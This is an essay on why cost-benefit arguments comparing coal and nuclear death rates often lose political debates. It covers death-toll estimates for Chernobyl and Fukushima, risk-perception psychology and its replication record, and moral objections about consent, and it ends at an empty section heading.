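# Why cost-benefit arguments often lose political debates about energy

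## The argument, and what counts as winning

A cost-benefit argument holds that a policy is right because its benefits, summed over everyone, exceed its costs. Governments use such arguments to judge roads, medicines and safety rules, and people on many sides of energy debates use them too. The best-known energy example is the argument that a country choosing between coal and nuclear power should choose nuclear, because coal kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Researchers disagree about the size of this gap but rarely about which source kills more people. Even so, the argument has often lost. Voters have rejected reactors, towns have refused to host them, and Germany closed its last three in 2023 while it still burned coal.

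### How the sum works

The analyst first counts harms, usually deaths from accidents and pollution, and divides them by the electricity produced to get deaths per terawatt-hour. One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Without the division, coal would look bad partly because the world burns so much of it.

A coal plant does its damage steadily, while a reactor does most of its damage in a rare accident or not at all. To compare them, an analyst can calculate the expected value of the damage by multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An accident that would kill 10,000 people and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in any year has an expected toll of one death a year. An analyst who uses expected values therefore treats it as equally bad as a machine that kills exactly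 one person every year.

Most popular energy comparisons divide past deaths by past output instead of estimating the chance of an accident from engineering models. They therefore use the historical frequency of disasters as the probability. This works well for coal, which kills people every year, but less well for sources where one event dominates the record. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, the source of most of the figures in circulation, puts hydropower at 1.3 deaths per terawatt-hour since 1965. The 1975 Banqiao dam failure in China accounts for about 171,000 of the 176,000 deaths. Without it, the rate would be 0.04.

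The analyst then converts deaths into money to compare them with construction costs and electricity bills. The value of a statistical life is the amount officials assign to preventing one death in a large population. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental guidance* (2021) bases it on what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to cut their own chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death.

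That $14.2 million is the department's current figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*. It has risen from $9.1 million for 2012 as prices and incomes grew. Officials still have choices to make about such values. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed in 2023 to count a child's life at twice the adult value, and a Federal Register (2026) notice records the economist W. Kip Viscusi's objection that the idea had "no sound rationale".

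All that remains is to add up the columns and compare the totals.

### Fifty terawatt-hours of coal and of nuclear power

Fifty terawatt-hours is a year's electricity for about 7.5 million Europeans, or roughly the annual output of six or seven large reactors. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes 24.62 deaths per terawatt-hour. For nuclear power, it divides 2,747 deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that the world's reactors generated from 1965 to 2021, which gives 0.028 deaths per terawatt-hour.

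- Coal: 50 × 24.62 = 1,231 expected deaths. At $14.2 million each, $17.5 billion.
- Nuclear: 50 × 0.028 = 1.4 expected deaths. At $14.2 million each, $20 million.

Converting the deaths to money keeps the ratio at about 870 to 1 and shows how large the deaths are next to other costs. The coal deaths come to 35 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than most American households pay for the electricity itself.

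Other estimates of the same cost are much lower. In 2009 the US National Research Council put the hidden damage from American coal power in 2005 at $62 billion, or 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Externalities of Electricity Generation*. The association represents the nuclear industry, so it has no obvious reason to pick a low number for coal. Cleaner American plants, lower estimates of deaths and a lower price per death probably all contribute to the tenfold gap.

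A complete cost-benefit analysis would also include construction, fuel, reliability and climate damage. The version that circulates in public debate usually stops at deaths.

### Where the coal figure comes from

Death certificates don't list coal plants as a cause of death, so researchers estimate pollution deaths from how much a plant emits, where the wind carries it, how many people breathe it, and how much each increase in exposure raises their risk of dying. Henneman, Choirat and colleagues (2023) used this method for 480 American coal units in *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation*. They estimated people's yearly exposure to particles from those units and compared it with individual death records from Medicare, the public health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

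The older figure, 24.62, comes from *Electricity generation and health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007), a paper in *The Lancet* that compared power sources using methods from earlier European studies. Sauvons le Climat (2023), a French campaign group, breaks an identical total for the United Kingdom into 24.5 deaths from pollution and 0.12 from accidents, so mine explosions hardly affect the result.

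Our World in Data considers the figure too low for the whole world because European plants have strict pollution controls, Chinese plants tend to be closer to cities, and newer research finds air pollution deadlier than researchers thought in 2007. Its rough correction gives a global coal rate of 93 to 224 deaths per terawatt-hour. Another table, *Mortality rates (deaths per TWh) from energy sources* (2015), lists 100 for the world, 160 for China and 15 for the United States. At those rates, the same 50 terawatt-hours of coal power would kill about 750 people in the United States and 8,000 in China.

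Some readers find even the figure of 24.62 for coal hard to believe. nuceng.ca's *The Risk of Coal Production* accepts that nuclear power is safer than coal but calls the coal death rate "unbelievably high". It traces the rate to ExternE, a European Union project that estimated the external costs of energy, and to ExternE's position that air pollution has no safe threshold. If very small exposures still do a little harm, the deaths across hundreds of millions of people add up to a large number that nobody can observe directly, and the same problem arises with radiation.

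### How Chernobyl changes the nuclear figure

The standard nuclear figure includes 433 deaths for Chernobyl. Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* counts two workers who died in the explosion, 28 workers and firemen who died of acute radiation sickness within weeks, and 19 survivors of radiation sickness who had died by 2006, many of them from unrelated causes. The other 384 are an upper estimate of deaths from thyroid cancer among people who were children or teenagers at the time and drank contaminated milk. That estimate assumes that radiation caused a quarter of the 19,233 cases in this group, and that 8% of the patients whose cancer was caused by radiation will die of it.

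The nuclear figure includes 2,314 deaths from Fukushima, only one of them from radiation. By the Japanese government's count, the other 2,313 people died from the stress and disruption of evacuation. They make up about five-sixths of the deaths in the nuclear figure, but attributing them to the nuclear evacuation is uncertain because the earthquake and tsunami had wrecked the same region.

Missing from the 433 is anyone in the wider population who died, or will die, of cancer after a very small dose. This is the main source of disagreement. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, set out three estimates in IARC's *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (2018). The toll rises as the population widens:

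- 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 people with the highest exposure, chiefly clean-up workers and evacuees
- 9,000 among about six million, once residents of the other contaminated areas come in
- 16,000 among the 570 million people of Europe, with an uncertainty range of 6,700 to 38,000

WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) publicised the estimate of 4,000 deaths, which some readers mistook for the total death toll. The average European in the largest group received about 0.5 millisieverts from Chernobyl over twenty years, compared with about 20 from natural background radiation.

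These estimates rest on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, even at the lowest doses. The calculation multiplies the combined dose of everyone exposed, measured in person-sieverts, by a risk per person-sievert. WISE, an anti-nuclear information network, reports a higher estimate from the radiation consultant Ian Fairlie, who multiplied 400,000 person-sieverts by 0.1 fatal cancers per person-sievert to get 40,000 deaths. IARC's figures imply a smaller combined dose, about 285,000 person-sieverts, and a lower risk, roughly 0.056.

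The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, expects no adverse health effects in the general population, and Our World in Data accepts that view. Our World in Data also cites a study that found no higher cancer rates in parts of Ukraine closer to the plant. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because 16,000 deaths would be too few to notice among the several hundred million cancers expected in Europe by 2065 from other causes. IARC itself doubts that the deaths could ever be detected in national statistics.

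The table puts each Chernobyl toll through the same calculation. Every nuclear row includes the 2,314 Fukushima deaths.

| Deaths assumed from Chernobyl | Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Expected deaths for 50 terawatt-hours | In money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 433 | Our World in Data | 0.028 | 1.4 | $20 million |
| 4,000 | WHO | 0.065 | 3.3 | $46 million |
| 9,000 | IARC | 0.12 | 5.8 | $83 million |
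| 16,000 | IARC | 0.19 | 9.5 | $134 million |
| 40,000 | Fairlie, via WISE | 0.44 | 22 | $310 million |
| Coal, for comparison | Our World in Data | 24.62 | 1,231 | $17.5 billion |

The choice of death toll changes the nuclear figure about fifteenfold but doesn't change the ranking. Nuclear power would be as deadly as European coal only if Chernobyl had killed about 2.4 million people. However, the usual comparison is lopsided, because the coal figure includes deaths from tiny exposures across huge populations and the toll of 433 leaves them out. Including them on both sides would mean using a toll of something like 16,000, which would make coal about 130 times as deadly as nuclear power, not 870.

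The gap between coal and nuclear power narrows further when measured in years of life lost, which give less weight to deaths late in life. Sauvons le Climat's European estimates are 122 years per terawatt-hour for coal and 9 for nuclear power, a ratio of about 14.

A more direct challenge came in February 2026, when *National analysis of cancer mortality and proximity to nuclear power plants*, published in *Nature Communications*, compared cancer deaths across US counties with their distance from reactors. It associated living near reactors with an average of 4,266 cancer deaths a year among people aged 65 and over. American reactors generate roughly 800 terawatt-hours a year, so if they caused all those deaths, the rate would be about 5 per terawatt-hour. That is nearly 200 times the standard figure, but a third of the American coal rate. However, the study measured distance, not radiation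 dose, and an association with distance does not establish that the reactors caused the deaths. Alwadi, Alahmad and colleagues (2026) published an author correction to the paper in April.

### What is utilitarian about the method

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. Cost-benefit analysis shares its structure because the analyst looks only at consequences and adds them up. Each person's death gets the same weight, so the death of a miner who chose a dangerous job counts as much as the death of a child who drank contaminated milk.

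The analyst also does not need to ask who gains and who loses. Suppose a reactor replaces a coal plant. Several million people downwind each get a slightly lower chance of early death, and a few thousand people near the reactor take on a small new risk. The total is the same whether the neighbours are rich or poor, whether or not they agreed, and whether or not anyone compensates them. Economists often reply that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but the test does not require them to do so.

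Cost-benefit analysis resembles strict utilitarianism, but it adds up money instead of wellbeing, and a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Officials reduce this problem by using the same average value for every life.

In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) applied the method on the largest scale. Using death rates of 60 per terawatt-hour for coal and 4 for gas, he calculated that up to 9.5 million deaths could have been prevented by 2015 if reactor building had kept up its early pace instead of stalling in the 1970s. He adds that his paper does not explore why building stalled, which leaves open whether the safety argument had anything to do with it.

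### Four ways to win

People can mean different things when they say an argument succeeded or failed. The argument may change a belief, so that someone who thought reactors were deadlier than coal plants now thinks the reverse. It may change an attitude, so that someone who opposed nuclear power comes to favour it. It may win a vote or a law, or help a particular site get its permits and be accepted, or at least tolerated, by its neighbours. Researchers measure changes in belief and attitude with surveys, while the other outcomes are recorded in votes, laws and construction permits.

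Changing people's beliefs takes more than correct arithmetic, because they have to hear a figure and trust its source before they accept it. WHO reported in 2005 that accurate information about radiation had existed for years in the areas around Chernobyl. Either it had not reached the people who needed it, or they did not trust it and did not act on it.

Someone can also accept every number and still oppose nuclear power. The comparison with coal supports nuclear only if coal is the alternative. Our World in Data estimates 0.04 deaths per terawatt-hour for wind and 0.02 for solar, about the same as nuclear, and warns against drawing conclusions from such small differences. These death rates therefore give someone who wants to replace coal with wind turbines no reason to want a reactor.

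A favourable attitude does not produce a law either. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion* reports a 2024 poll in which three-quarters of Americans said they favoured nuclear energy, but a voter who mildly favours reactors may choose a candidate for other reasons. Legislators also have to consider budgets, coalition partners and people angry enough to organise.

A law does not settle where anything gets built. A reactor that replaces coal saves lives across a region or a continent, while the construction traffic and the accident risk fall on one district. The district's residents could weigh the costs and benefits to themselves alone and reasonably reach a different answer from the national one.

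A town may accept a reactor for the jobs and tax revenue without anyone there changing their mind about radiation, and a parliament may approve one because gas has become expensive. So whether a reactor is built or cancelled is poor evidence of whether the safety argument persuaded anybody.

There are four competing explanations for why the cost-benefit argument loses so often. Many engineers and psychologists hold that people misjudge the risk, fearing rare disasters more than the numbers warrant and hardly noticing the steady harm from coal. Others hold that the calculation omits what matters morally, a position some members of Germany's Ethics Commission took after Fukushima, and that people may understand the figures perfectly well and still be right to reject the argument. A third group of researchers argues that people who distrust the company or ministry presenting the calculation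 have little reason to accept its inputs. The fourth view is that costs and organised interests decide the matter, and that reactors would succeed or fail on price and political power whatever the public thought about deaths per terawatt-hour.

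## The view that the public misjudges the risk

Many supporters of nuclear power believe that the cost-benefit calculation is right and that the public misjudges the risk. Coal is far deadlier whichever estimate of Chernobyl's death toll one accepts, so a voter who tolerates a coal plant but fears a reactor seems to be mistaken about which is more dangerous. Psychologists explain that hardly anyone has death statistics available when thinking about a hazard, so people rely on mental shortcuts, which tend to make them overestimate rare, dramatic causes of death and underestimate common, undramatic ones.

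Mental shortcuts would explain more than ignorance does. If people were only guessing, some would overrate the danger of reactors and others the danger of coal, and the mistakes would roughly cancel across an electorate. Shortcuts bias most people in the same direction, so they can produce a majority for the deadlier option.

### Ease of recall

Psychologists have studied one of these shortcuts, the availability heuristic, since the early 1970s. People who use it judge an event to be common if they can easily remember or imagine examples. This usually works because common events come to mind more easily, but a recent disaster or a vivid film can make a rare event easy to remember or imagine too. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives *Jaws* and *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about a reactor accident, as examples of films that could distort people's judgement.

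In one set of studies, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. The researchers gave one group a starting figure of 50,000 annual deaths in motor vehicle accidents. People usually knew which causes killed the most and the fewest. But they overestimated the rare causes, underestimated the common ones, and thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many.

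Combs and Slovic then counted the deaths that two newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts, reported in alternate months over a year. The table shows six of the causes.

| Cause of death | Deaths a year per 205 million Americans | People's estimate | Deaths reported in the Oregon paper | Deaths reported in the Massachusetts paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 99 | 564 | 36 | 25 |
| Flood | 205 | 736 | 4 | 10 |
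| Homicide | 18,860 | 5,582 | 278 | 208 |
| Emphysema | 21,730 | 2,848 | 1 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 1,476 | 0 | 1 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 7,109 | 12 | 4 |

Emphysema, a lung disease, killed about 220 times as many people as tornadoes, but people estimated that it killed only five times as many. Deaths from coal pollution resemble deaths from emphysema. They happen one at a time, usually to older people, and the death certificate names a common illness. By contrast, the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents each have a name, a date and photographs.

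People's estimates tracked the number of deaths the newspapers reported, with a correlation of about 0.70, but the newspapers may not have caused the mistakes, since editors may also print what readers already find interesting. The estimates also depended heavily on the starting figure. When the researchers gave another group the 1,000 annual deaths from electrocution instead of the motor vehicle figure, some estimates changed by as much as a factor of five. People's ranking of the causes is therefore better evidence than their numerical estimates.

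If ease of recall shapes judgement, reassurance can backfire. Slovic and his co-authors imagine an engineer who lists every unlikely way that radioactive waste buried in salt could escape, in order to show that burying it is safe. Some listeners might go home thinking they had never realised so many things could go wrong.

In *Precautions against What* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that this heuristic, ease of recall, combines with the way opinions spread within a group to help explain why perceptions of risk differ between countries.

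### Feelings and small probabilities

People also judge a hazard by how they feel about it, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. A technology can be both dangerous and useful, yet people who rate its risks as high tend to rate its benefits as low. In a 2000 study, this pattern grew stronger when people had to answer quickly. Information designed to make a technology more or less appealing also changed people's judgements of both its risks and its benefits. People seem to base both judgements on one general feeling about the technology.

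Slovic and his co-authors report that opponents of nuclear power saw its risks as unacceptably great and its benefits as low, often regarding it as a supplement to energy sources that were already adequate. The same people did not dread diagnostic X-rays, which also expose the body to radiation. The psychologists suggest that the public associates reactors with nuclear weapons, an origin X-rays do not share. Peters and Slovic (1996), in *The Role of Affect and Worldviews as Orienting Dispositions*, found that people's feelings about nuclear power and their broader views about how society should work each independently predicted support for it.

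Strong feelings may also lead people to concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. In the best-known experiment behind the idea, from Rottenstreich and Hsee's 2001 paper *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

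If an accident would kill 100,000 people and has a one in two million chance of happening in any year, its expected toll is 0.05 deaths a year, but someone who neglects the probability reacts to the 100,000 deaths.

People sometimes ignore unlikely disasters instead of overreacting to them. The same psychologists give examples in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985). Few homeowners on American flood plains bought flood insurance, even when the government subsidised it heavily. In laboratory experiments, people preferred to insure against small, fairly likely losses and often refused to insure against large, unlikely ones. Fewer than 20% of American motorists wore seat belts at the time. The chance of dying on a single car trip, about one in 3.5 million, seemed too small to bother with, but over a lifetime of some 40,000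 trips it was about one in 100.

People sometimes treat a small probability as zero and sometimes react to it almost regardless of how small it is. Anyone who claims that the public misjudges the risk of nuclear power has to explain why people ignore the small chance of a flood but worry about a reactor accident with little regard for how unlikely it is.

### How one accident becomes a national fear

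Part of the explanation may lie in what happens between an event and the people who hear about it. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, compare society to a stereo receiver that can turn a signal up or down. Scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends each receive information about a hazard, drop some of it, add their own interpretation and pass it on. They single out four features of that information:

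- its volume, because repeated coverage draws attention to one danger and away from others
- the amount of dispute, because arguments between experts make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard
- the degree of drama
- the symbols attached to it, such as the mushroom cloud for nuclear energy

People who hear about an accident look for what it implies about the future. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little alarm outside the victims' families, because people understand trains. A small reactor accident can cause widespread alarm if people take it as a sign that the operators do not understand or control the technology.

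People who hold this view use the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania as their main example. They thought the radioactivity released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner, brought stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power. Operators around the world also shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks. Those are the riskiest stages of operation, so public alarm may have added to the physical danger.

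The same process can also reduce concern. Kasperson and his co-authors cite indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious hazards that cause little worry. Coal pollution would fit well on that list, although they do not include it.

This account only partly supports the coal comparison, because Kasperson and his colleagues reject the idea of a true risk that society then distorts. They argue that technical assessments leave out real harms, such as lost confidence in institutions, and that public reaction can correct the omission. In their view, whether Three Mile Island was a minor accident depends on which harms one counts.

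*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) offers a theory that is more critical of the public. In an availability cascade, people repeat a claim, which makes it easier to recall and therefore more plausible to the next person, who repeats it in turn. Some people join in because they know little about the hazard and reasonably take other people's alarm as evidence. Others privately doubt the claim but go along with it because objecting would make them unpopular.

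Their main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where the discovery of buried chemical waste became a national scandal in 1978. They describe an imaginary resident who at first thinks the press is overreacting. She finds neighbours who agree with her and reads a few sceptical editorials. As the weeks pass, fewer people voice doubts, and she begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. Eventually she joins the majority, which leaves the remaining sceptics with one fewer ally.

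Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who start cascades on purpose, such as environmentalists who warn of "another Three Mile Island". Many are sincere. An anti-nuclear activist may believe passionately in the danger because all her friends do and constantly talk about it. Companies use the same techniques, and some campaigns do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem.

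According to this theory, two countries with the same reactors and the same evidence could reach opposite opinions because the first reports differed. Those opinions could then persist, because anyone who learned that the original fear was mistaken would still face disapproval for saying so. Kuran and Sunstein add that cascades can suppress worry about dangers that kill many people.

Kuran and Sunstein's evidence in "Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" comes mostly from three American scares: Love Canal, the apple chemical Alar, and the crash of TWA Flight 800. They chose cases in which they believed the public had overreacted, and their claim that Love Canal was essentially harmless is open to dispute. These cases show how a false alarm could spread, but not how often public alarm is false or whether alarm about nuclear power is.

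### What people mean by "risky"

Showing that the public is mistaken about a risk requires knowing what people are trying to estimate. In the classic study, *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979), members of the League of Women Voters, college students, members of a business and professional club, and a group of risk experts rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item rated 200 was judged twenty times as risky as the least risky one.

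The League members and the students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 activities and technologies. The club members ranked it eighth and the experts 20th. The experts ranked surgery, swimming, X-rays and ordinary electric power as riskier than the other groups did.

The researchers then compared the ratings with the best available estimates of how many people each activity killed in a year. The correlation was 0.92 for the experts, who seemed to take "risk" to mean annual deaths, and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the three lay groups. The expert group had only 15 members and the lay participants were not representative of the American public, but the gap is large.

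Lay people's disagreement with experts about nuclear power does not show that they are ignorant of its past death toll. Slovic and his co-authors reported in 1985 that opponents of nuclear power recognise that few people have died from it. They also found that lay people give answers fairly close to the technical estimates when asked for annual deaths instead of risk. Many of them would therefore learn little from a table of past deaths.

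The disagreement is mostly about future accidents. In the 1979 study, researchers asked people how many more deaths each activity would cause in a disastrous year than in an average one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and more than 25% expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government assessment, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. It put the odds against an accident that large in the following year, with 100 reactors operating, at about two million to one. A later official review judged the assessment's margins of error too narrow.

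This is the best evidence in the study that people had overestimated the danger, but the comparison is biased in the experts' favor. Prompt deaths exclude cancers that appear years later, and nobody told the respondents to leave those cancers out. IARC's largest estimate for Chernobyl, published decades after the accident, was 16,000 deaths, almost all delayed, so an answer somewhat above 10,000 no longer looks absurd. An answer of 100,000 or more still looks absurd, because it exceeds even the 40,000 deaths that Fairlie calculated for Chernobyl, where the reactor lacked the containment building that American plants have.

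The groups also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether people choose the risk, whether they can control it and whether it could kill many people at once. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on all the undesirable characteristics. The ratings overlapped heavily, because people tend to think they understand and control the risks they choose. The researchers reduced the nine characteristics to two using factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many overlapping measurements with a few underlying ones.

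Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk* placed 81 hazards on a map with two axes, dread and unfamiliarity. Hazards score high on dread when people see them as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, unfairly distributed and imposed. They score high on unfamiliarity when they are new, invisible, poorly understood by science, or slow to show their harm. Bicycles are low on both axes. Microwave ovens were unfamiliar then but not dreaded, while handguns were dreaded but familiar. Nuclear reactor accidents are in the far corner of the map, high on both axes.

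Dread matters much more than unfamiliarity in how the public perceives risk. In the 1985 paper, people saw hazards that scored higher on dread as riskier and wanted them regulated more strictly, while unfamiliarity had little relationship with perceived risk. The experts' risk ratings had no relationship with dread or unfamiliarity.

The map explains why people fear reactors more than dams or cars with similar or worse safety records, but it cannot show that they are wrong to. Some of the qualities that make up dread, such as whether a danger is imposed on people or could kill thousands at once, may be reasons to object to a technology.

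### The same numbers, with and without the name

If people oppose nuclear power because of its death rate, they should treat it like any other source with the same death rate. Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, tested this with 1,226 Americans. Each person chose a mix of power sources that would cut carbon dioxide emissions, using information about each source's expected deaths and injuries. Only half of them also saw the sources' names, so the rest chose without knowing which one was nuclear power.

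Respondents who saw the technologies' names gave nuclear power a share of the electricity mix 6.6 percentage points smaller than those who did not. Abdulla and his co-authors attribute the difference to dread, and calculate that dread leads people to choose 40% less nuclear generation in 2050 than they otherwise would.

Both groups in the experiment had the same risk figures, so missing information cannot explain the gap. Dove and Clark report in *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*, a university news article about the research, that the figures included the number of deaths in each technology's worst accident, so averages did not hide the disasters.

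It is less certain that dread explains why the name made a difference. The word "nuclear" brings to mind everything a respondent has heard about the subject, including radioactive waste, weapons and reactors that went far over budget. If a respondent cut the nuclear share because of cost, this calculation would count the cut as dread. The names of the other technologies matter too. Shares of an electricity mix must add up to 100%, so a respondent who likes the sound of solar power must take its extra share from something else, and may cut nuclear without fearing reactors at all. Respondents who saw the name could also have doubted the risk figures beside it, which those who did not see it had no reason to do.

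If the 6.6 points and the 40% describe the same difference, people who could not see the name gave nuclear power about 16.5% of the mix, and people who could see it gave nuclear about 10%. Reactors already supplied about a fifth of American electricity. In that case, hiding the name would reduce resistance considerably without creating demand for more reactors than the country already had.

Abdulla and his colleagues concluded, as Dove and Clark describe it, that making reactors safer and telling people about it will not be enough to persuade them to choose more nuclear power. Slovic and his co-authors had predicted in 1985 that information campaigns about safety would do little to reduce opposition. They thought convincing evidence of benefits might do more, especially during an energy shortage. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) reported the experiment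 but doubted its practical importance, arguing that the huge cost of new plants was a greater obstacle than public fear.

### How well the psychology has held up

The research behind the view that the public misjudges the risk has a mixed record. Since about 2011, psychologists have repeated many well-known experiments with larger samples and have often failed to get the original results.

Slovic's group collected the ratings of hazards again in 1987 and got similar results. Two larger studies have also confirmed that people who see a technology as riskier see it as less beneficial, and that changing one judgement can change the other. However, emphasising a technology's low benefits did not make people see it as riskier, although the original theory predicted it would.

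Probability neglect has done worse in replication. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2001 research, by the international Many Labs 2 project in 2018, and records it as a failure. The original prediction was that people would favour emotionally attractive prizes more when the prizes were uncertain, but Many Labs 2 found a very small effect in the opposite direction. This weakens the general theory. However, the project repeated the choice between a kiss from a film star and cash, not the payments to avoid an electric shock, which are closer to the fear of a reactor accident.

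Lerner and Keltner argued in 2001 that fearful people see more risk than angry people do. *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments* (2025) reports a replication with 780 Americans that supported their theory for optimism about risk in general, but not for optimism about negative events. The result for negative events would matter most for nuclear power, because a reactor accident is a negative event.

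The identifiable-victim effect, the supposed tendency to help one named person more readily than many anonymous ones, is the weakest of these findings. Writers use it to explain why statistics about air pollution leave people unmoved. In a 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, people who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave about twice as much to charity as people who read statistics about hunger in Africa. A later meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found an average effect close to zero across many such experiments. Maier, Wong and Feldman then repeated part of the 2007 research with hypothetical donations and found no effect.

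The explanation is only slightly weaker without this effect. The effect never fitted nuclear power especially well, because most of the deaths that people fear from a reactor accident are anonymous cancer deaths, and most deaths from coal are anonymous too. The evidence that people misjudge how common different causes of death are, and that they dread some hazards more than others, is much stronger than the evidence that emotion makes them ignore the odds.

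### Giving experts more weight

If the public systematically misjudges risk, laws that follow public opinion will protect people from the wrong things. Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the US Supreme Court soon afterwards, made this argument in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. He proposed that a small group of career civil servants, with experience in several agencies and some insulation from politics, compare risks across the government and move effort to where it would save the most lives.

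Kuran and Sunstein also want to protect officials from sudden waves of public demand. They propose independent scientific review of regulations, wider use of cost-benefit analysis, a stronger role for the White House office that reviews new rules, and a public website with the scientific evidence on each risk. They also recommend anonymous surveys, since people may tell a pollster doubts they would not voice at a town meeting. In energy policy, these reforms would give more influence to people who compare deaths per terawatt-hour and less to people alarmed by the latest accident.

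The proposal assumes that experts make fewer mistakes, which is plausible for counting deaths but less so for predicting rare accidents. Slovic and his co-authors describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that he thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. Viscusi and Gayer also give examples of government policies that suffer from the same behavioural biases as individuals, as well as from political biases.

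The democratic objection would apply even if experts made no mistakes. A decision about nuclear power affects who bears a danger and what sort of society people live in, and citizens have a right to decide such questions even if they know less physics. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) make this argument against Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy*. Kahan is a leading proponent of cultural cognition, the theory that people accept or reject claims about risk according to the values of their group. He and his colleagues argue that regulating a risk often means endorsing one group's vision of society over another's, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this choice. They concede that hiding it might be the best defence of Sunstein's programme, because it could spare a country a bitter fight over values. They would prefer procedures that respond to the public while remaining rational and respecting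 people with different outlooks, but they admit that these are hard to design.

Insulated officials also face a practical difficulty, because they can write a safety standard but cannot make a town welcome a reactor or stop voters from electing a government that promises to close it. Slovic and his co-authors similarly argued in 1980 that managing hazards requires the cooperation of many ordinary people, and that excluding them would gain some efficiency now but leave the public less informed later.

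Kuran and Sunstein ask officials to defer to scientists on purely factual matters and to discount demands that rest on false information, but they leave judgements of value to democratic politics. For example, they write that even if regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating coal-fired power plants, the government need not put bicycles first, because citizens may have well-considered reasons to treat one kind of danger as worse than another. By the same reasoning, a government could accept every figure in the comparison between coal and nuclear power and still need to ask its citizens which danger they would rather live with.

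## The view that the sum leaves out what matters morally

Some philosophers think that voters who reject the comparison between coal and nuclear power may not be making a mistake. Someone can accept that coal kills far more people per terawatt-hour and still have good reasons to refuse a reactor, because that figure leaves out who agreed to the danger, who profits from it, how long it lasts and whether it could ruin a whole region at once. Most of these features also belong to the dread axis of Slovic's map of hazards, but psychologists studied them as causes of fear rather than as reasons to object.

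In her book *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the American philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued that whether a risk is acceptable depends on consent, fairness and the possibility of catastrophe as well as on its size. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes five technical meanings of "risk" in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). One is the expected value of an unwanted event, which is the meaning an engineer chooses by measuring risk in expected deaths. In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), a talk for the Swedish environment ministry, he rejected the idea that a probability-weighted average settles how serious a risk is, because it leaves out people's rights, consent and fair treatment.

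### Consent

Critics of the cost-benefit sum argue that people who live near a reactor bear a small risk that somebody else chose for them, and that a favourable total does not mean they consented. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on a patient against his will cannot justify it by proving that the operation raised his life expectancy.

Economists have a partial answer, because they base the value of a statistical life on what people will pay to reduce their own risks. But a person who would pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death has not agreed to accept that chance for $142. People usually ask for more to take on a risk than they would pay to remove it, and some would refuse at any price.

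Requiring everybody's agreement would be unworkable, because one objector could block a reactor and another could block the wind farm or power line meant to replace it. Hansson instead proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to have risks imposed on them, meaning a right that holds unless something stronger outweighs it. A government may override the right if the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Road traffic roughly fits, since each driver faces risk from the others and gets to drive in return.

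A reactor could pass this test if its neighbours benefit from the electricity, and if people in other districts put up with dams, chemical works and motorways. It would fail if one poor district got the reactor, the waste store and the incinerator, even if the expected deaths were the same in both cases.

### Who gains and who bears the danger

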